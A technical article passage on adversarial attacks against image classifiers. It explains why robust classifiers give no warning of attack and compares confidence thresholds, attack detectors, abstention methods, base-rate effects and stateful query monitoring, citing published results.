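Comparing accuracy over a range of budgets is also better than comparing it at a single one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, one network was more accurate than another at a budget of 4/255, by 54% to 45%, but less accurate at larger budgets.

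Not all of these comparisons require much computation. A longer attack can only lower a network's measured robustness, so a new candidate needs no further testing if, at every budget that matters, it does worse under a short attack than the current network does under a full one.

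## Why a robust classifier gives no warning of an attack

A robust classifier returns a label and a list of probabilities for every picture, whether or not someone has attacked it. It gives no warning of an attack because adversarial training does not reward warnings. In the min-max formula, the label y stays the same whatever change δ the attack makes, and the loss falls when the network gives the correct category a higher probability on the attacked picture. If the network lowered that probability to signal an attack, the loss would rise.

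TRADES directly penalizes differences in output that an alarm could use. If training brought this penalty to zero for every permitted change, the classifier would give a picture and its attacked version identical probabilities. An alarm that used only those probabilities would then go off equally often on attacked pictures and on their clean originals, so its detection rate would equal its false alarm rate.

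Real networks do not fully achieve this. In the earlier TRADES example, the network gave "cat" 90% on the clean picture and 60% on the attacked one. But the operator sees only the output for the attacked picture, and an unaltered blurry photograph could also produce 60%. The hidden layers may hold clearer traces of an attack, so some researchers train separate detectors to look for them.

### Ten thousand attacked pictures

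Suppose an attacker alters all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and sends them to the leading model. By RobustBench's figures, the model labels 7,371 correctly and 2,629 incorrectly. It would have misclassified 632 of those 2,629 without an attack, so the attack caused the other 1,997 errors.

The operator receives 10,000 labels, all in the same form, and can't tell from them that any attack took place, whether it was resisted or successful. Accuracy has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the operator can't measure the drop without the correct labels, which aren't available in normal use.

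A login system that rejects a wrong password can record the attempt and lock the account after several failures. A robust classifier that resists an attack does not signal that one occurred, so the operator has no incident record, no reason to block the sender and no prompt to have a person look at the picture. The attacker can therefore keep trying new pictures. If each one has a 21% chance of success, as in this example, and the attempts are independent, ten pictures give a 91% chance of at least one success.

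Even a complete record of the attacks a classifier resisted would not expose every attacker. Someone with a copy of the model can test pictures privately and submit only those that fool it. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) notes that attackers without a copy often use a substitute model to limit their contact with the target and avoid detection. An attacker who queries the target may need thousands of attempts per picture. The server's traffic log could reveal these attempts, but the classifier's answers would not.

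### How confident robust models are

The classifier already outputs a confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class. If attacks lowered this confidence, the operator could have a person check every picture whose confidence fell below some threshold.

Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust models with ordinary networks of the same designs, using clean images and images attacked with PGD and Square Attack. The ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and under PGD they were typically more confident in their wrong answers. The robust networks were less confident overall. Under attack, they remained more confident in their correct answers than in wrong ones, so a successful attack tended to lower confidence.

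Robust models have low confidence even without an attack, typically 60% to 70%, as Salvatore and colleagues measured. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 robust models and found nearly all of them underconfident. For example, the large WideResNet of Wang and colleagues is right on 93% of clean pictures, but its average confidence is about 27 points lower.

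Ledda and colleagues explain this with a problem that has two categories, cat and dog. Among pictures that look alike to the network, a share z show cats, and an attack can lower the probability of the correct category by β. The probability of "cat" that minimises the loss under attack is

```
α = z − β · (2z − 1)
```

When z = 0.95, the best answer is 95% without an attack and 77% with β = 0.2. If the network still gave 95%, the attack would reduce the probability of "dog" to zero on the few dog images, making their loss infinite. The formula treats β as fixed, although training changes it, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

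A classifier can be less confident without being better calibrated. It is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures of 0.19 for robust networks and 0.67 for ordinary ones. The 0.67 figure cannot be the usual average error, because the average confidence of a network with 95% accuracy can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 points, and a highly confident network's average confidence cannot be far below its accuracy.

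*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), by contrast, reports slightly worse calibration with adversarial training on ImageNet. Across 11 pairs of models, calibration error was 0.0056 with ordinary training and 0.0068 with adversarial training, though the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. Among all 326 models in the study, robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. Adversarial training therefore reduces overconfidence more reliably than it improves calibration.

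### How well a threshold separates right from wrong

An alarm can work without good calibration, as long as wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results from Grabinski and colleagues for two CIFAR-10 designs.

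| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks' confidence is misleading, while the robust networks' confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect predictions very well. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a robust model's confidence can detect PGD attacks.

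That conclusion covers only successful attacks. Their detection test compared correct answers on clean pictures with wrong answers on attacked ones, and left out the attacks that the network resisted. A threshold that works well on this test lets confident correct answers through, including those on attacked pictures. In the example above, it could flag many of the 1,997 overturned answers, but it would miss most of the 7,371 resisted attacks. It would also flag some unaltered pictures that are hard to classify.

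The attacks in this test were also not set up to produce confident mistakes. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, when two categories are almost tied and neither can have much more than 50%. This is probably why the ordinary networks' confidence also reveals the attack. Averaged over all the models, robust networks were hardly better than ordinary ones at detecting Square Attack, so Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks' advantage under PGD comes from having trained on similar attacks.

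### When the attacker aims for high confidence

An attacker who knows about the threshold can look for a wrong answer that passes it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, built such an attack by changing PGD's goal. Instead of lowering the probability of the correct category, it raises the highest probability of any wrong one:

```
max over δ in S of [ max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ) ]
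```

The threshold was set to reject at most 1% of the clean pictures that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, an adversarially trained network had a robust error of 61.3% without the threshold and 60.9% among the pictures that passed it. The AUC was 0.65, below the 0.96 that Grabinski and colleagues measured on other networks under ordinary PGD. On SVHN, the threshold lowered the error from 56.9% to 54.9%. Rejecting 2% or 5% of the correctly classified clean pictures helped only slightly more.

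Robust networks have low confidence even when they are right, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold for detecting attacks. Suppose 1% of a network's correct answers on clean pictures have a confidence below 35%. An operator who accepts false alarms on only 1% of these answers has to set the threshold at 35%, and an attacker can then avoid detection by getting the network to 36% confidence in a wrong category. A higher threshold would catch more attacks but also reject many correct answers.

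Stutz and colleagues also started the attack from random noise. In five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, 72% to 79% of the resulting pictures passed the threshold, although they depicted nothing.

The network in the 61.3% test was small, and its robust error was more than twice that of the leading model, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger models. But the test shows much better than the AUCs above how a threshold would perform against a deliberate attacker. Stutz and colleagues' remedy is to change the training target so that the classifier gives attacked pictures low confidence and can abstain.

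### Attacks on the confidence itself

If a person reviews every low-confidence answer, an attacker can do harm without changing any label. The attacker can raise the confidence of a wrong answer so that it escapes review, or lower the confidence of many correct answers to fill the reviewer's queue. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that orders unnecessary tests because an attacker has lowered the confidence that its diagnostic system reports.

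*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) showed that such attacks need only a few queries to distort the confidence of both convolutional networks and transformers. The defences it tested, including some designed for the purpose, still had significant limitations. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) also found that attacks significantly harm calibration, and proposed worst-case bounds on calibration under attack.

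Adversarial training limits the damage, because a network's confidence is more stable when its probabilities change little under attack. Ledda and colleagues attacked their 23 robust models with 150 steps of PGD at the usual budgets. The attack raises the probability of whichever label the network already favours. The confidence figures below are estimates calculated here from the models' accuracies and calibration errors.

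| Robust network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Average confidence, clean | Average confidence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 66% | 73% |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 87% | 78% | 93% |
| Swin-L (2023) | ImageNet | 79% | 63% | 72% |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | ImageNet | 63% | 57% | 83% |

The attack changes the newer networks' calibration less, and they remain underconfident even after it. The older ImageNet network's average confidence ends up 20 percentage points above its accuracy.

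Ledda and colleagues conclude that people can rely on existing robust models instead of building a special defence for confidence, but their own test with unfamiliar pictures is a reason for caution. They mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with others from ten CIFAR-100 categories that the networks had never seen, and used the spread of the probabilities to tell the two groups apart. An attack on the unfamiliar pictures lowered the AUC from 0.84 to 0.67 for the WideResNet-70-16 in the table. For another robust WideResNet, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which means the network typically gave more confident predictions for the unfamiliar pictures than for the familiar ones.

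### Evidence from vision-language models

One defence against attacks on confidence is to train the confidence signal to ignore them. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, using four models that answer questions about pictures. They first showed that pixel changes within 8/255 could leave every word of an answer the same while lowering the confidence of right answers and raising that of wrong ones. Across seven measures of confidence and twelve pairings of a model with a dataset, the AUC fell below 0.5 in 83 of 84 cases. This attacker knew which answers were right, but an attacker without that knowledge also pushed the AUC below 0.5 for the two measures tested that way.

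Khanmohammadi and colleagues then trained probes, small networks that read a model's hidden layers and estimate whether its answer is right. They rewarded the probes for giving the same estimate before and after an attack. In one case, with a weak reward, the AUC was 0.865 on clean pictures and 0.061 under attack. At the strongest resistance they reached, the AUC under attack rose to 0.385, but the AUC on clean pictures fell to 0.629. That probe had lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on clean pictures and was still worse than guessing under attack. No probe in any of the twelve pairings was both informative and robust.

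As in the argument about the TRADES penalty, rewarding a stable output removed useful information from it. But this result applies only partly to robust image classifiers. The probes read fixed hidden layers, so they could become stable only by ignoring whatever the attack changed. Adversarial training of an image classifier changes the hidden layers too, and the robust networks of Grabinski and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on clean pictures. The result is therefore mainly a warning to anyone who plans to add a confidence probe to a finished network. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not retrain the vision networks, and they leave open whether a confidence signal can be both informative and robust.

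## Adding a detector or an option to abstain

A robust classifier's output does not reliably reveal an attack, so detecting one requires another method. A separate detector can inspect each image, the classifier can learn to abstain when an image looks suspicious, or the operator can monitor what each user sends.

### Detectors trained beside the classifier

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to a middle layer of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They froze the classifier's weights, attacked every training picture, and trained the detector to tell the attacked pictures from the originals. On attacks that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%, the detector was right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of these attacks changed each colour value by at most four brightness levels, a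 change people cannot see.

The detector had partly learned patterns specific to the attacks it was trained on. A detector trained on many-step attacks also worked against FGSM, but one trained on FGSM did not work against many-step attacks. When the attacker also used the detector's gradient, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then trained the detector against this attacker, recomputing the attack for every batch as in adversarial training, and the detector's accuracy rose above 70%. But that attack could change each pixel value by only one brightness level.

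Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector and nine others. An attacker who knew about the detectors could evade each of the ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Evading the detector of Metzen and colleagues required a change 34% larger in ℓ2 norm than the one needed to fool the classifier alone, but people still could not see the change.

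Six of the ten also did much worse than their designers had believed against an attacker who did not know about them. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but it caught only 81% of a stronger attack's pictures and flagged 28% of unaltered ones. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the border of a digit picture is nearly always blank and attacks leave faint marks there. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and unaltered ones.

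Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, detect attacks by comparing a picture's CLIP embedding with those of ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". The method needs 200 clean pictures from the dataset and no access to the classifier. They tested it against seven standard attacks on the classifier. CLIP has no resistance to attacks of the usual size, so an attacker who knew about this detector could probably fool both networks at once.

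*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when each picture is altered slightly in six ways, including rotation and blurring. Against PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255, this check separated clean from attacked pictures with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the classifier's confidence. On clean pictures, confidence predicted mistakes better, and the check took 8 to 15 times as much computation. An attacker can evade the check by aiming for stable answers, but far fewer of the attacks then succeed.

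### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting whether someone has altered a picture is closely linked to working out what it originally showed. The theorem covers any system that can reject a picture instead of labelling it. Such a system is robust on a picture at budget ε if it labels the clean picture correctly and, after any change of size up to ε, either rejects the result or still labels it correctly.

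Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers:

- If the detector accepts the picture, return its label.
- If the detector rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label.

This classifier resists every attack of size up to ε/2. Call the original picture x and the attacked one x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different picture, x′, but that one is also close to the original:

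```
distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε
```

The detector gives the right label to every picture it accepts within ε of x, so the label of x′ is right too.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The search makes the classifier too slow to use, because it covers up to about 10^2,930 pictures for a single CIFAR-10 picture and a search radius of 4/255. But the construction needs no new training data, so it can serve as a check on published claims. If a detector's reported results imply a slow classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have made an unrecognized breakthrough or the attack they tested it with was too weak.

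Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects a picture whenever some other picture within ε/2 would get a different label, so it also rejects clean pictures on which the classifier is not robust. Applied to the leading CIFAR-10 model, this construction would give 73.7% accuracy both on clean pictures and under attacks of up to 16/255. Setting computation aside, the option to reject therefore roughly doubles the attack budget that a model can withstand.

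### Twelve implausible detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers reported false alarms and missed attacks separately, so Tramèr combined them into a cautious estimate:

```
robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − clean errors − false alarms − missed attacks
```

One CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% error rate on clean images, had a 20% false alarm rate, and missed 19% of attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 4, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. By the theorem, a slow classifier would then have at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best real classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. The table shows other examples.

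| Dataset | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Of these five claims, only the one for the CIFAR-10 detector at 8/255 is plausible. Twelve of the 14 papers implied a classifier better than the best of the time, mainly because most had tested attacks that ignored the detector and then treated the result as if it covered every attack. Some had tried attacks that took the detector into account, but these were probably weak. One MNIST test allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another category. An attacker allowed changes that large can replace one digit with another, yet the detector appeared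 to catch most attacks.

The theorem does not prove any of the 12 claims false, because they could all be true if unlimited computation at test time could make a classifier far more robust. Tramèr doubts this, because adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, which suggests that the limit is data rather than computation. Certified defences, whose accuracy figures are proven, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

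### Training the classifier to lose confidence

Stutz, Hein and Schiele, whose attack defeated a confidence threshold on ordinary robust networks, changed the training target so that a threshold would work. In their confidence-calibrated adversarial training, half of each batch is clean and keeps its usual labels. The other half goes through that same attack. The network then learns to be less certain the larger the change:

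```
target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every category)
λ = (1 − size of the change / ε)^ρ
```

With ten categories and ρ = 10, the target probability for the correct category is 100% on a clean picture, 41% after a change of one tenth of the budget, and almost exactly 10% after a change of half the budget. Stutz and colleagues expected the network to stay uncertain beyond the training budget too. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to answer confidently up to the edge of the budget, and there is no obvious way to extend that answer beyond it.

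Stutz and colleagues tested the network against attackers who knew about the threshold and aimed for high confidence. For each type of change, they ran seven attacks with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted a picture as lost if any attack got past the threshold. Although the network had trained only on ℓ∞ changes, it resisted larger ℓ∞ changes and ℓ2, ℓ1 and other unfamiliar attacks better than a network with ordinary adversarial training did, and it had higher clean accuracy. These tests are far stronger than those behind most detectors, though Stutz and colleagues were testing their own method.

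They also give a small example in which the new target removes the loss of accuracy. The example has only two pictures, exactly ε apart, with different labels, and 60% of the inputs are the first picture. Adversarial training trains the classifier towards both labels at both points, so its error is at least 40%. Confidence-calibrated training trains it towards the correct label on each clean picture and towards uncertainty after the attack, so the correct label gets the highest probability at both points and the error is zero. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 pictures from different categories are much further apart than the usual ε, so this exact conflict should be rare there.

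Of the methods here, this comes closest to reversing what adversarial training does to the alarm. The network is meant to lose confidence on every attacked picture, including those it could have labelled correctly, so the operator gets a warning instead of an answer. That is a good exchange if a person can look at the picture, but it also lets an attacker stop the classifier from answering by making changes that nobody can see.

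### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

Researchers evaluate selective classification by coverage, the share of pictures the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 60 pictures out of 100 and gets 3 of them wrong has 60% coverage and 5% risk. A stricter threshold for answering usually lowers both.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared adversarial training methods on this basis and found that higher robust accuracy did not reliably improve the choice of which pictures to answer. With at most 5% of answers allowed to be wrong, three strong CIFAR-10 methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked pictures. At 26%, an operator facing 10,000 attacked pictures would get 2,600 answers, up to 130 of them wrong, and would have to handle the other 7,400 pictures another way.

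Their own method, evidential adversarial training, replaces the softmax with amounts of evidence. The network gives each category a number that is zero or more, adds one, and divides by the total:

```
α_c = evidence_c + 1
S = sum of all α_c
probability of category c = α_c / S
```

With ten categories, 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the rest give "cat" a probability of 91%. With only two units for "cat", its probability is 25%. The system abstains if the entropy of the ten probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, exceeds a threshold. The entropy is 0.50 in the first example and 2.21 in the second, out of a maximum of 2.30.

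Training combines two losses. One rewards evidence for the correct category on clean images. The other penalises any difference between the logarithms of the α values before and after an attack, and the inner attack searches for the change that maximises this difference. The table compares the method with IKL-AT, the earlier method with the highest robust accuracy in the same setting. The ranking score is the AUC for separating right from wrong answers, calculated here from the accuracies and risk figures that Sournac and colleagues report.

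| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Ranking score, clean | Ranking score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Oddly, both networks separate right from wrong answers better under attack than on clean pictures. This is probably because Sournac and colleagues used AutoAttack and PGD, which, unlike the attack by Stutz and colleagues, do not aim for confident mistakes. Evidential training seems to improve on earlier training methods when they are compared on equal terms, but it is unproven against an attacker who knows the abstention rule.

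The system also does not report attacks, because its penalty, like the one in TRADES, discourages the differences an alarm could use, those between its outputs on original and altered pictures. It abstains on pictures that are hard to classify, whether or not anyone has altered them.

### Adversarial training for the detector

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, left an ordinary classifier unchanged and adversarially trained the detector. Their method, RADAR, trains the detector on clean pictures and pictures that an attacker has optimised to fool both networks. The attacker has full access to both and alternates between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, so that progress on one does not undo progress on the other.

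Before this training, the CIFAR-10 detectors had an average AUC of 1.00 against plain PGD and 0.13 against the informed attacker. Afterwards, they had 0.98 against the informed attacker, with a budget of 16/255. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, about 2% of attacks succeeded. The classifier was not retrained, so its clean accuracy did not change.

Tramèr's check makes these figures hard to believe. The classifiers average 93.3% clean accuracy. Subtracting 5% for false alarms and 2% for missed attacks leaves about 86% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. That implies that a classifier without detection, though a slow one, could reach about 86% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leader on RobustBench reaches 73.7% at that size, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues reaches 75.0%.

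Lapid and colleagues also found that attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Success rates reached 17% in some tests with smaller budgets. Lapid and colleagues saw the attacker's progress stall after a few steps and took this as a sign of robustness, but an attack can also get stuck on a detector that isn't robust. The detectors are clearly harder to fool than before, but it will be unclear how much harder until someone attacks them with a method that does not stall.

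A newer design has much weaker results, but they are easier to trust. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep an ordinary classifier and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the correct label from attacked pictures. The system rejects a picture if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. Each category has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean pictures.

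During training, the attack is designed to make the classifier choose a particular wrong category, mislead the verifier, and imitate the pattern of internal activity that real pictures of that category produce. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call this pattern the category's signature. The finished system does not use the signatures, so it needs only one pass through each network.

The attacker in the tests knew the whole system. The table shows how many of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier.

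| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Same attack, verifier trained without signatures | ℓ2 attack, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 51% | 96% |
| SVHN | 57% | 53% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | – | 38% |

Four simpler detectors, including a confidence threshold, let through 97% to 100% of ℓ∞ attacks aimed at them. The verifier is clearly better, and the improvement comes from adversarial training rather than the signatures. Without adversarial training, the verifier let through 99.8% of attacks. Removing the signatures made it better at catching attacks but less accurate on clean pictures.

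The CIFAR-10 result easily passes Tramèr's check. Clean errors of 7%, false alarms of 5.5% and missed attacks of 57% leave a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, and existing classifiers already do much better at half that budget. The ℓ2 figure is also less bad than it looks, because a budget of 3.0 is six times the usual one. But each attack aimed at one wrong category chosen in advance, and an attacker who accepts any mistake should do at least as well.

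The leading robust classifier, with no detector, loses only about a fifth of its correct answers to attacks of the same size. That network is far larger than the verifier's ResNet-18, so the comparison is weak evidence about which idea is better, but it does mean that adding a verifier to an ordinary classifier is a poor substitute for a strong robust one. The verifier is an adversarially trained classifier, and its disagreement with an ordinary network triggers the alarm. So someone who already runs a robust classifier could test the same arrangement by adding an ordinary network.

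### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that worked as advertised could be useless where attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million pictures, of which ten are attacked, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%:

```
true alarms  = 10 × 0.95       = 9.5
false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01  ≈ 10,000
```

The operator receives about 10,000 false alarms and nine or ten true ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a person takes 20 seconds to check each flagged picture, checking them all takes more than 55 hours. If the system abstains instead, about 10,000 honest users get no answer.

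The false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add only half an attack to the total. In the table, detection stays at 95% and only the false alarm rate changes.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about half |

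Real detectors catch fewer attacks when they are set to raise fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught 39% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 22% at a 1% rate. At the 1% rate, it would find about two of the ten attacks in the example above.

A much larger share of alarms are true where attacks are common. If 100,000 of the million pictures are attacked, the detector in the example raises 95,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones. Operators can therefore tell little about a detector's usefulness from its published AUC until they have estimated how often attacks occur.

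### Watching the sender instead of the picture

The system can also count alarms for each sender. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, an honest user who sends 100 pictures can expect one, and has less than one chance in ten million of setting off ten. An attacker who sends 100 attacked pictures would set off about 95. In practice false alarms are not independent, since a user with a poor camera may trigger them repeatedly, but a count is still much better evidence of an attack than a single alarm.

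Query monitoring looks for an attacker's repeated attempts, which can run to tens of thousands of nearly identical pictures, rather than for signs that a single picture was altered. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing a compressed description of each query and raising an alarm when a user's new pictures are too similar to earlier ones. This method easily detected the leading attacks of the time, though the paper also describes a strategy for attacking such monitors.

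The 2019 system compared pictures slowly, ran only on small datasets, and cleared its memory after each detection. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) replaced the slow comparison with short fingerprints of parts of each picture, which it checks against a database shared by all accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), such systems cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

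Attackers then learned to adjust the direction and size of each change so that no two pictures are similar enough to trigger the alarm, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains. A lower similarity threshold would catch them, but it would also flag honest users who send similar pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the order of the classifier's answers to tell an attacker's queries from ordinary video frames. An attacker chooses each picture based on the classifier's previous answers, so the probabilities are related from one query to the next. The researchers expect no such relation for ordinary video frames. Their system first collects similar queries, using a comparison with secret random settings that an attacker cannot easily predict, and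 then checks them for this relation over time.

Lee and colleagues' monitor detected up to 100% of four standard attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier system. It also withstood an attack that probes the monitor and adapts to it. A 6% rate would still overwhelm a busy service with false alarms if attackers were rare, so an alarm might be better grounds for slowing an account down than for closing it.

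Monitoring avoids much of the difficulty that defeated earlier detectors because it does not depend on recognising an altered picture. But an attacker can prepare the picture on a substitute model, as *AdvQDet* (2024) also describes, and then needs to send the target only one picture. The monitor has nothing to compare that picture to, so the only protection left is the classifier's own resistance.
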